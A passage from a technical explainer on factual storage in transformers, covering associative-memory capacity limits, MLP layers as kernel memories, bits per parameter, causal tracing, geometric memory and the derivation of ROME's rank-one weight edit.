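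### How the best matrix beats the plain sum

Giorlandino and colleagues compared the scores in the plain sum and the best matrix, scaled so that rival scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the plain sum, the right scores vary as widely as the rival scores. Many right scores are far higher than necessary, and a few fall below a rival score. The best matrix doesn't change the distribution of rival scores, but it raises nearly all right scores to just above $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, the level of the strongest rival. Its capacity is four times that of the plain sum because it does very little to raise right scores that are already high enough.

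Close to the capacity limit, the correct output for nearly every stored pair scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a small error in the query can change the answer.

Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the limit using a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of rival values. For a full matrix, the simplified and original problems have the same threshold. The simplification also let them calculate the limit for a memory with a narrow middle layer, $W = QR^T$, where $Q$ and $R$ have $m$ columns each. The table gives the highest possible load $n \ln n / d^2$ and the number of pairs it implies at $d = 4{,}096$.

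| Width of the middle layer | Limit on $n \ln n / d^2$ | Pairs at $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| $m = d/4$ | 0.31 | about 400,000 |
| $m = d/2$ | 0.46 | about 580,000 |
| $m = d$ | 0.50 | about 630,000 |

Halving the width of the middle layer reduces the load by only 8%. At a quarter of the width, $Q$ and $R$ together contain half as many numbers as a full $W$ but reach 62% of its load. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that a suitable matrix reaches each of these loads in the original problem. For the two narrower layers, their proof that no higher load is possible covers only the simplified problem, though in their simulations both problems broke down at the same point.

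### Adding a nonlinearity

An MLP layer also has two matrices, but with a nonlinearity between them. Nichani and colleagues gave the first explicit recipe for storing facts in such a layer with a near-optimal number of parameters. They fill the input matrix with random numbers and build the output matrix from outer products, much like a correlation matrix memory. For an input $x$, the layer then returns approximately

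$$\sum_{l} v_l\,(x_l^T x)^p,$$

where the $x_l$ are the stored inputs and $p$ is a whole number that the designer chooses. The power suppresses crosstalk. With $p = 3$, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, while an exact match still counts as 1. For input size $d$ and hidden width $m$, the number of facts can grow in proportion to $md$, apart from logarithmic factors. When Nichani and colleagues trained small memories to at least 99% accuracy, the largest number of facts they could store grew at about this rate.

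They also put the layer into a one-layer transformer that had to pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens. Perfect accuracy was possible if either the MLP or the attention matrices had enough parameters for all the facts, and in training, more parameters in one could make up for fewer in the other. So someone editing $W_{out}$ can't assume the facts are stored there just because it has room for them.

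According to Dugan and colleagues, the guarantee falls short of the theoretical optimum by a factor of up to $(\log n)^{11}$, which exceeds a trillion for a million facts. The construction does much better than that in practice, but the proof doesn't explain why trained layers are so efficient.

### Every MLP layer is a Hebbian memory

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, closed most of this gap. Their starting point is an identity that takes one line to prove. Write the layer as $W\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ includes everything up to the nonlinearity and $W$ is the output matrix. Run any set of inputs through it, and record each key $k_i = \varphi(x_i)$ and each output $y_i = W k_i$. Then

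$$\sum_i y_i k_i^T = W \sum_i k_i k_i^T = WC, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \Big(\sum_i y_i k_i^T\Big)\,C^{-1}.$$

The output matrix is thus the correlation matrix memory of the layer's own inputs and outputs, multiplied by the inverse of the key covariance $C$. This is the least-squares memory formula, with the layer's actual outputs in place of the target values. Garcia and colleagues call the result a whitened kernel memory because, for a new input $x$, the layer returns a sum of the recorded outputs, each weighted by the kernel $k_i^T C^{-1} \varphi(x)$. This kernel measures the overlap between the recorded key $k_i$ and the new key $\varphi(x)$, corrected for the key covariance.

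The identity holds whenever $C$ is invertible, which requires enough varied examples to cover all directions of the hidden layer. A layer with random weights satisfies it as well as a trained one does, and a sample of gibberish recovers the same $W$ as a list of capital cities. Because anyone can write the layer as an associative memory of almost any examples, the identity doesn't show whether training stored facts as key-value pairs or, if it did, which pairs it stored.

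The identity is more useful for building layers than for interpreting them. If every MLP layer is a kernel memory, then designing one comes down to choosing a kernel with little crosstalk. Garcia and colleagues multiply two random projections of the input, component by component, which approximately squares the overlaps. They then sum outer products to get the output matrix. What they track is the decoding margin, the gap between the right score and the best rival score. For random keys and values, it is at least

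$$1 - c\,\sqrt{\frac{n \log n}{md}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The margin stays positive if $md$ is larger than a constant times $n \log n$. The layer therefore stores $n$ facts in on the order of $n \log n$ parameters.

A counting argument shows that no design can improve on this rate. With $b$ bits for each of $P$ parameters, a layer has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings. There are $n^n$ ways to assign one of $n$ answers to each of $n$ keys, and each needs its own setting, so $bP$ must be at least $n \log_2 n$. The construction is slightly further from this bound than its parameter count suggests, because that count treats the parameters as real numbers. Garcia and colleagues show that with limited precision the construction needs an extra logarithmic factor in total bits.

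### Margins and real embeddings

A positive margin is enough for correct recall if the layer receives exactly the stored input. In a transformer, attention produces that input, and irrelevant tokens in the text make it noisy. Garcia and colleagues tested this by training an attention layer, freezing it, and inserting separately trained MLPs of 16 different widths, each trained on 2,048 facts. An MLP answered every fact correctly on its own once its smallest margin was above zero, but the combined model was less accurate until the margin was clearly positive. Dugan and colleagues had already found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how well a transformer can use it.

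When keys and values aren't random, the required number of parameters grows with the square of three penalties. One measures how crowded the keys are, and another measures how crowded the values are. The third measures whether the facts a query activates by mistake are also the ones with the most easily confused answers. This plausibly happens with facts about neighbouring cities.

To test the rate on realistic vectors, Garcia and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, and recorded 500,000 inputs and outputs of the MLP in its middle layer. They then built new MLPs to store between 512 and 16,384 of these pairs with 98% recall. The number of parameters again grew roughly as $n \log n$. This result supports the scaling on real embeddings, but the pairs came from arbitrary tokens rather than facts, and the experiment measured the new MLPs rather than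 Qwen's own. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis covers constructed MLPs in a single-layer transformer, and they leave the layers of pretrained models to future work.

The best closed-form construction in the paper still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent on the same random facts. The theory now predicts how storage grows with size, but the construction doesn't capture how a trained layer stores more facts per parameter.

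### When some facts matter more than others

All these results require every fact to be recalled correctly. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024) studies how the error falls as the memory grows when some facts appear more often than others. Nichani and colleagues derive a matching lower bound on the error. A memory with $B$ bits can hold about $B/\log M$ facts when there are $M$ possible answers, and its error is lowest when it stores the most frequent ones. If the fact of rank $x$ appears with a probability proportional to $x^{-a}$, with $a > 1$, the facts left out have a total probability proportional to $B^{1-a}$, so the loss can't fall faster than this.

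Halving the loss takes twice the memory when $a = 2$ and four times the memory when $a = 1.5$. This scaling resembles the smooth power laws by which language models improve with size, and it suggests that a model with too little capacity loses rare facts first.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

We can compare these limits with trained models by counting bits per parameter. Choosing one of $n$ answers takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so a matrix at the threshold $d^2 = 2n \ln n$ stores $1/(2 \ln 2)$, or about 0.72, bits per parameter, whatever its size. The guarantee for the plain sum is a quarter of this, 0.18 bits per parameter.

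In the best-known measurement for trained transformers, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained several kinds of models on made-up biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that reaching this figure required 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that 100 exposures gave only 1 bit per parameter. According to the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded each parameter to 8 bits.

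Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead, so that the models had no patterns to learn. They calculated how many fewer bits it takes to encode the data with the trained model than without it. As the dataset grew, this difference levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision added only 9%, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data.

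The number of bits stored per parameter depends heavily on the setup. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a different family of transformers memorised random labels at 0.78 bits per parameter, in an experiment modelled on the one by Morris and colleagues. The table shows how many parameters each figure implies for storing one fact with a million possible answers (19.9 bits).

| Memory | Bits per parameter | Parameters per fact |
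|---|---|---|
| Plain outer-product sum, guaranteed | 0.18 | 111 |
| Best possible matrix | 0.72 | 28 |
| Transformer, random labels | 0.78 | 25 |
| Transformers, biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 20 |
| Transformers, biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-style models, random strings, 16-bit | 3.51 | 6 |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The two theoretical figures exclude the embeddings, which are assumed to be given, and the random strings test compression rather than answers to questions about a subject. Still, the trained models fall within a factor of about five of the best linear memory, so they aren't mysteriously efficient or wasteful. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The 0.78-bit result suggests that this range is too narrow.

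Basareh and colleagues dispute that the number of parameters needed grows linearly with the number of facts. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random triples, showing each fact up to 40,000 times and searching extensively for the best training settings. The smallest width that allowed perfect recall grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, $n$. The attention and MLP layers together therefore needed a number of parameters proportional to $(\log n)^2$, far below $n \log n$.

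This doesn't violate the counting bound, because training also adjusted the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. The vocabulary grew with the number of facts, so the embedding table alone had on the order of $n \log n$ entries. The theorems for matrices and MLP layers assume fixed random embeddings, so the layer has to store all the facts. In these models, training could fit the embeddings to the facts, and the embeddings probably ended up storing much of the information.

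## How well the memory model describes trained transformers

Any MLP layer can be written as an associative memory, so the algebra alone can't show that a trained model stores facts this way. Experiments on trained models suggest that early and middle MLP layers take a vector for the subject and return a set of its properties. The experiments give much less support to the idea that each fact is stored in a separate location, and recent work on small models finds some facts in the embeddings instead of the MLP layers.

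### Two readings of the same layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that every neuron of an MLP layer is one memory. Neuron $i$ has a row $u_i$ in the input matrix and a column $w_i$ in the output matrix. Its activity $c_i = \sigma(u_i^T x)$ depends on how well the input $x$ matches the row, and the layer returns

$$m = \sum_i c_i\,w_i.$$

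The linear associative reading, which the editing methods use, starts from the same formula but treats the whole list of activities as a single key $k$ and the whole sum as its value $Wk$. One fact then involves many neurons, each of which takes part in many facts.

| | Each neuron is a memory | The whole matrix is the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Key | one row of the input matrix | the activity of all neurons together |
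| Value | one column of the output matrix | the layer's whole output |
| Expected of a single neuron | responds to a recognisable pattern and predicts what follows it | nothing in particular |
| To change one fact | replace one column | change many columns a little |
| Facts at risk from an edit | those that use the same neuron | those whose keys overlap with the edited one |

In the strict form of the per-neuron reading, each stored key activates exactly one neuron, so a layer of GPT-2 XL could hold only 6,400 memories, one per neuron. The linear reading allows many more because patterns of activity can overlap, as long as the right answer only has to score highest.

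Geva and colleagues tested their interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For 160 of these neurons, they collected the 25 text openings that activated the neuron most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the openings. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6, and 65% to 80% of the openings fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as openings ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows.

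The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues took the opening that activates each neuron most and checked whether the word that follows it is the one the neuron's column favours most. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers. That is still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so the columns do contain predictions.

A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons at once. In at least 68% of cases, the top-scoring word for the whole layer was not the top-scoring word for any single neuron. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stores one fact, but they fit a memory whose keys are patterns of activation across the layer.

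Single neurons are still useful for interpretation. Many researchers train sparse autoencoders, extra networks that split a layer's activity into features a person can read. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the layer's own neurons are almost as readable. But a readable neuron may respond to a topic that thousands of facts share.

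*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) projects the whole keys and values of a small transformer trained on made-up facts onto two dimensions. Prompts that led to the same answer had similar keys and values, while those for a quite different fact were clearly separate. The linear reading would predict this, although a two-dimensional picture is only a rough check. Crosstalk between facts with the same answer does little harm, because the extra vector points to the right answer. It becomes a problem when someone edits one of those facts and wants the others to stay unchanged.

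### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced causal tracing, a way to find which vectors inside a model carry a fact. The method runs the model repeatedly on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every internal vector and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the embeddings' own standard deviation. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
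3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one internal vector, at one token and one layer, with its recorded clean version. The rest of the computation continues as usual. If "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information about the answer.

The drop from the clean to the corrupted run is the total effect, and the recovery in the restored run is the indirect effect of the restored vector. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a similar Space Needle prompt, in which noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

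Over 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues measured an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single vector recovered at most 8.7 points, almost half of the loss, and this happened at layer 15 on the last token of the subject ("le" in this example). Restoring vectors in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them.

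Meng and colleagues then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Researchers restore several neighbouring layers together in these measurements (ten in Hase and colleagues' example), so the results identify a range of layers rather than a single one.

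These numbers do not show whether the MLP layers compute the missing information or only pass it on. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a clean vector at the last subject token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, so their effect had depended on the MLP layers above them. Vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern.

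Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector for the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the same process by blocking it at different points. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly when nothing was blocked.

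They first stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject, over a window of neighbouring layers. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

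By then, the vector at the last subject token contains a great deal of information about the subject. Geva and colleagues used this vector to score the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final vector, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gave tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Not counting common words, close to half of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

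The model extracts the answer from this mixture mostly through attention. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the model's answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention selects it rather than just copying the most prominent word.

The MLP memory at "le" thus seems to return many things about the Space Needle, including "Seattle". This agrees with the tracing results, but it means that the value in each memory "pair" corresponds to a subject, and a single fact is only part of that value.

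Attention also stores some facts in its own weights. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head had a matrix that linked the subject directly to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24 to 45. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) counts the value and output matrices of attention, along with the MLP layers, as associative memory.

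All the results about top words depend on reading internal vectors with the model's final scoring step. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this method is an approximation and is less accurate in early layers. The 60% drop from blocking attention doesn't depend on this method.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose the layer for their editing method, ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP layer. Hase and colleagues asked whether this choice makes sense for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing measures the strongest effect.

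They took 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly, traced each one, and edited it at nine different layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain. An edit that raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores $0.97/0.98$, or 0.99.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing also located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing them in layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor edit, still worked.

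A ceiling effect probably explains part of this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% may reflect failures at the last layer.

It can't be the whole explanation, however. Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and with GPT-2 XL and zsRE. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it, and other editing methods, including fine-tuning. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in a task that imitates tracing, where the edited model has to give the true answer while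 noise hides the subject, but even there tracing added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. This is close to Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture about the middle layers. One problem is that the explanation seems to require that the order of layers hardly matters. Meng and colleagues cite work in which swapping layers had little effect, but Hase and colleagues cite work in which it did great damage.

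The tracing results stand despite this objection. Tracing measures where vectors carry information about a fact, and the knockout experiments by Geva and colleagues support its main findings with a different method. Tracing also helped to find the right token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than elsewhere. But a fact's strongest trace doesn't identify the best layer for editing it.

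A successful edit also doesn't show where the original fact was stored, because an edit can write a new pair into a matrix with spare capacity whether or not that matrix held the old one. Hase and colleagues caution that models larger than GPT-J may behave differently.

### How far apart are the keys?

The output matrix is linear by construction, so testing the linear interpretation requires examining how much the keys of different facts overlap.

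Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025), in *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, measured the angles between keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. Keys from randomly chosen tokens were relatively close to orthogonal, so there was little crosstalk between them. Keys from the subject tokens used in factual recall were significantly less orthogonal. For comparison, two random directions in the 6,400-dimensional key space of GPT-2 XL typically have a cosine of about 0.0125, so they are within one degree of a right angle.

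This result is unfavourable for editing because the editing methods use these subject keys, which are less separated than measurements on the average token suggest. Writing to one key also changes the output for keys that overlap with it, so Gupta and colleagues expect side effects on related knowledge.

The result is still compatible with the linear reading, because a least-squares memory can correct for overlapping keys. Training may have adjusted the matrix for overlaps among the facts it already stores. A new write isn't adjusted for overlaps unless the editor corrects for them, for example with the key covariance $C$.

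Kim, Ozkara and Park (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs*, note that the internal vectors of trained transformers also differ from the random vectors of the theory in that a few coordinates with very large values dominate them. They studied a linear memory whose answer vectors have much larger values in some coordinates than in others and whose facts differ widely in frequency. In the regime they analyse, as the problem grows, the matrix retrieves almost none of the facts after a single step of either gradient descent or Muon, an optimiser that gives all directions of an update equal strength. If the step first rescales each row of the update to the same length and then applies Muon, the matrix retrieves almost all of them.

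Kim and colleagues applied the idea to full training runs, using an optimiser that also rescales updates across layers. In training Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, this optimiser reached the same loss as Muon with 9.6% fewer tokens on average. So the memory model can help researchers find better ways to train current language models. The result is only indirect evidence about how models store facts, because the loss covers everything a model learns and the new optimiser isn't the one in the theorem.

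### Memories that form during training

In small models, researchers can watch a memory form. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, start from what a training step does to a single matrix. Suppose the matrix receives a fixed embedding $e_z$ for the input token $z$, and the model scores each possible next token $j$ with a fixed vector $g_j$. If the correct next token is $y$ and the model currently gives token $j$ the probability $p_j$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the matrix by

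$$\Delta W = \eta\,\Big(g_y - \sum_j p_j\,g_j\Big)\,e_z^T.$$

This update is the outer product of an error and an input. Like the delta rule, it adds the right answer and subtracts what the matrix already predicts. After many steps, the matrix equals a scaled copy of its starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products $g_j e_i^T$. Ordinary training therefore produces a correlation matrix memory if the embeddings stay fixed.

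Bietti and colleagues generated sequences from the statistics of character pairs in Shakespeare, but changed what followed certain trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character varied between sequences. A model therefore has to store the general statistics in its weights and copy the characters that follow triggers from earlier in the sequence. With a fixed set of triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

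They then simplified the two-layer model, using frozen random embeddings of 128 dimensions, and worked out the sum of outer products that each trained matrix should contain. For the attention matrices, they tracked the share of these pairs that the trained matrix retrieved correctly. The expected memories appeared in a consistent order. The output matrix of the second attention layer learned its pairs first, while attention was still spread evenly over the text. The matrices that direct attention could learn which tokens to attend to only after that. The model learned general statistics before it learned to copy. Late in training the match got slightly worse, because the attention output and the feed-forward matrix began to interfere with each other. The memory description was therefore good but not exact, even in a model designed to make it easy to check.

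Nichani and colleagues followed the same process for facts. One of their runs had 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers for each relation. The loss started near $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$, where the model guesses among all 32 answers, then stayed for a while at $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ before falling to zero. On this plateau the model had learned which answers belong to a relation but still ignored the subject. For example, it would name a random capital when asked for the capital of France.

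Nichani and colleagues call this stage hallucination. They prove that it occurs in a simplified attention model when subjects greatly outnumber relations, which means each relation appears in far more examples than each subject. They also observed it in a model with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings.

Storing facts and learning to look them up can be separate steps. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, gave a one-layer transformer a ready-made MLP memory of facts and trained it to use that memory to complete lists such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model has to work out the relation and then retrieve the fact. As few as eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. The same attention pattern emerged when the MLP had instead learned its facts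 in an earlier round of training.

### One value for every relation

In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the relation comes after the subject. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "le", the last token of the subject, can't contain the relation. The key at that token is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the architect or the height, so one value has to work for all of them.

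If a model waits until both the subject and the relation are available and uses the sum of their vectors, $s + r$, as the key, a linear memory returns $W(s + r) = Ws + Wr$. The subject and the relation then contribute to the scores separately, and Bietti and colleagues point out that such a memory can't store an answer specific to their combination.

A set of facts that Huang and colleagues use as an illustration shows why. Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, and Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. Take the score for Boston minus the score for New York. Let $j$ and $a$ be what Jack and Alice contribute to this difference, and $b$ and $w$ what "born in" and "worked in" contribute. The four facts require

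$$j + b > 0, \qquad a + w > 0, \qquad j + w < 0, \qquad a + b < 0.$$

The first two conditions add up to $j + a + b + w > 0$, and the last two add up to $j + a + b + w < 0$, so no linear memory can satisfy all four, however large it is.

The problem disappears if different relations never share answers. Nichani and colleagues use this in a design that stores all facts in attention. For "France", the memory returns the sum of all the answers that belong to France, such as its capital and its president. For "capital", it returns the sum of all capitals. Only "Paris" appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. This method fails for relations whose answers overlap, such as birthplace and workplace. An MLP layer can handle these too, because its nonlinearity can give each combination of subject and relation its own key, but only at a token where both are present.

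GPT-2 XL and GPT-J seem mostly to use another method, in which the subject's vector collects many properties and attention later picks one. *Factual Association*, a set of course notes (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), describes a test of how simple this selection is. For each relation, researchers replaced the model's whole computation from the subject's vector to the answer with one matrix and a constant vector, both calculated from a few examples. This reproduced the model's answers very well for some relations, such as the gender people associate with an occupation, but much less well for others, such as the chief executive of a company. The researchers could also apply the matrix in reverse to change a subject's vector, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar.

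The shared value constrains editing because the Space Needle's location, architect and height all come from the same vector. A new vector that changes the location to Paris has to keep the architect and height the same.

### Facts in the arrangement of embeddings

All of this assumes that embeddings are arbitrary labels and that the facts are in the matrices. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that trained models often store facts in the embeddings themselves. They treat each fact as a link between two entities $u$ and $v$ and compare two ways to score a link. With $\phi(u)$ for the embedding of $u$, these are

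$$\text{associative: } \phi(v)^T W \phi(u), \qquad \text{geometric: } \phi(v)^T \phi(u).$$

In an associative memory, the embeddings are nearly orthogonal and $W$ stores the links between entities, so two entities that never appeared together get a score near zero. A geometric memory encodes the links in the positions of the embeddings instead. Training places linked entities close together, so entities several links apart also end up closer to each other than unconnected entities are.

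Three entities in a chain, A–B–C, show the effect. The table of links has a 1 for A–B and B–C, and a 0 for A–C. Suppose the embeddings keep only the strongest pattern in this table, its top eigenvector, which is $(0.5, 0.71, 0.5)$ with eigenvalue 1.41. The memory becomes less precise, as the score for A–B falls from 1 to $1.41 \times 0.5 \times 0.71 = 0.5$. But it also gains an indirect connection between A and C, whose score rises from 0 to $1.41 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, although no training example linked the two. An entity with no link to A, B or C still scores 0 with each of them.

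Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this with a graph of many equally long arms that meet at one root. The model memorised every link and was trained on complete paths from the root to the tips of some arms. Given the tip of another arm, it then had to output the path from the root to that tip. The first step is the hardest, because the model must pick the right arm before it has output any of the path. An associative memory would have to chain one lookup for every link in the arm, and training gives no feedback on the intermediate lookups. The time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the arm. Trained transformers solved the task even on very large graphs, and so did Mamba, a different type of network.

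It is unclear why the geometry appears. It forms even when the training data contains only single links and no paths, and even when a list of links would take no more space. In a much simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace it to a tendency of training to favour the broadest patterns in the table of links, but they don't claim to have explained it for transformers.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives the most direct evidence against a key-value store, though only in a one-layer model. The model learned random facts about a set of subjects, with several relations that share the same possible answers. Each subject's embedding came to contain a sum of the vectors for its answers, and a small MLP used the relation to select one of them. The researchers then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings, built in the same way for an entirely new set of facts.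 The MLP returned the new answers without further training, which it could not have done if it had stored the old facts as pairs.

This would also explain why the small transformers of Basareh and colleagues needed so few parameters outside their embedding tables. However, *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) finds that lookup-style storage persists when the relations in the training data are symmetric. It also warns that geometric structure in a model's vectors can be incidental, so finding it doesn't prove the model uses it.

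These small models give every entity its own token and therefore its own embedding, but in a language model, a name like "Space Needle" consists of several tokens that also occur in other names. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues measured what share of a vector's top 50 words were related to the subject. It was 4.1% for the average of the name's token embeddings, 19.3% for the most informative single embedding, and close to half after the MLP layers. For most subjects, then, the embeddings can't be the main store. The MLP layers assemble the properties that the small models keep in the embedding, and the vectors they produce could still have a geometry of their own.

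Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that a geometric memory would limit editing. Each entity's position encodes its relation to all the others, so moving it would change many facts at once, whereas an editor can change one entry in a list of links without affecting the rest. Their evidence comes from symbolic tasks, and they present this limit on editing as a possibility.

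## Writing one fact into a layer

Researchers first tried this kind of edit on image generators. Bau and colleagues set out to change a rule inside StyleGANv2, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images, instead of retouching one image at a time. In a generator trained on photographs of churches, for example, they changed the rule for drawing domes so that the network drew pointed spires instead.

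"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" treats the weights of one layer in an image generator as a linear associative memory. In its example, a key is the vector of 512 features at one location in the half-finished image, and its value is the three-by-three patch of features that the layer draws there. Places with similar content, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys in different images, so giving one key a new value changes all those places. To make an edit, the user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another and marks a few other places where the change should apply. The method takes the new value from the pasted object and the key from the marked places.

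The table compares this edit with ordinary training on the same example, over 10,000 generated images of churches. The last column is the perceptual distance between the images before and after the edit, measured outside the domes. A distance of 0 means no difference.

| Method | Dome pixels changed correctly | Change to the rest of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory edit | 92% | 0.02 |
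| Training one layer freely | 81% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41% | 0.36 |

Restricting the change to one layer helped, but restricting the directions in which that layer's weights could move did most to protect the rest of the image. The spire edit used ten directions, while one was enough to remove the watermarks the generator had learned from stock photos. The unedited model put visible text in the middle of 64 of 1,000 images and at the bottom of 26. The edited model put visible text in none. Switching off the 60 neurons most closely linked to the text instead left it in four images and began to distort the churches.

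### Deriving the update

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* applied the idea to language models in a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Bau and colleagues had to search for the new weights by gradient descent because their layer applies nonlinear steps after the matrix. No such steps follow the output matrix in a transformer's MLP layer, so ROME can calculate the new weights directly with a formula.

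Let $W$ be the current matrix, $k_*$ the key of the fact to change and $v_*$ its new value. The new matrix $W'$ has to return $v_*$ exactly and keep the total error on all stored pairs as small as possible:

$$\min_{W'} |W'K - V|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*.$$

The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each component of the constraint. Meng and colleagues set the derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}|W'K - V|^2 - \Lambda^T(W'k_* - v_*)$ with respect to $W'$ to zero, which gives

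$$W'C = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

The old matrix satisfies the normal equation $WC = VK^T$. Subtracting this cancels $V$ and leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, so

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

Putting this into the constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The numerator is the error from the delta rule, the wanted value minus the current one. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited layer outputs exactly $v_*$ for the fact's key. The whole change is one outer product, so it has rank one.

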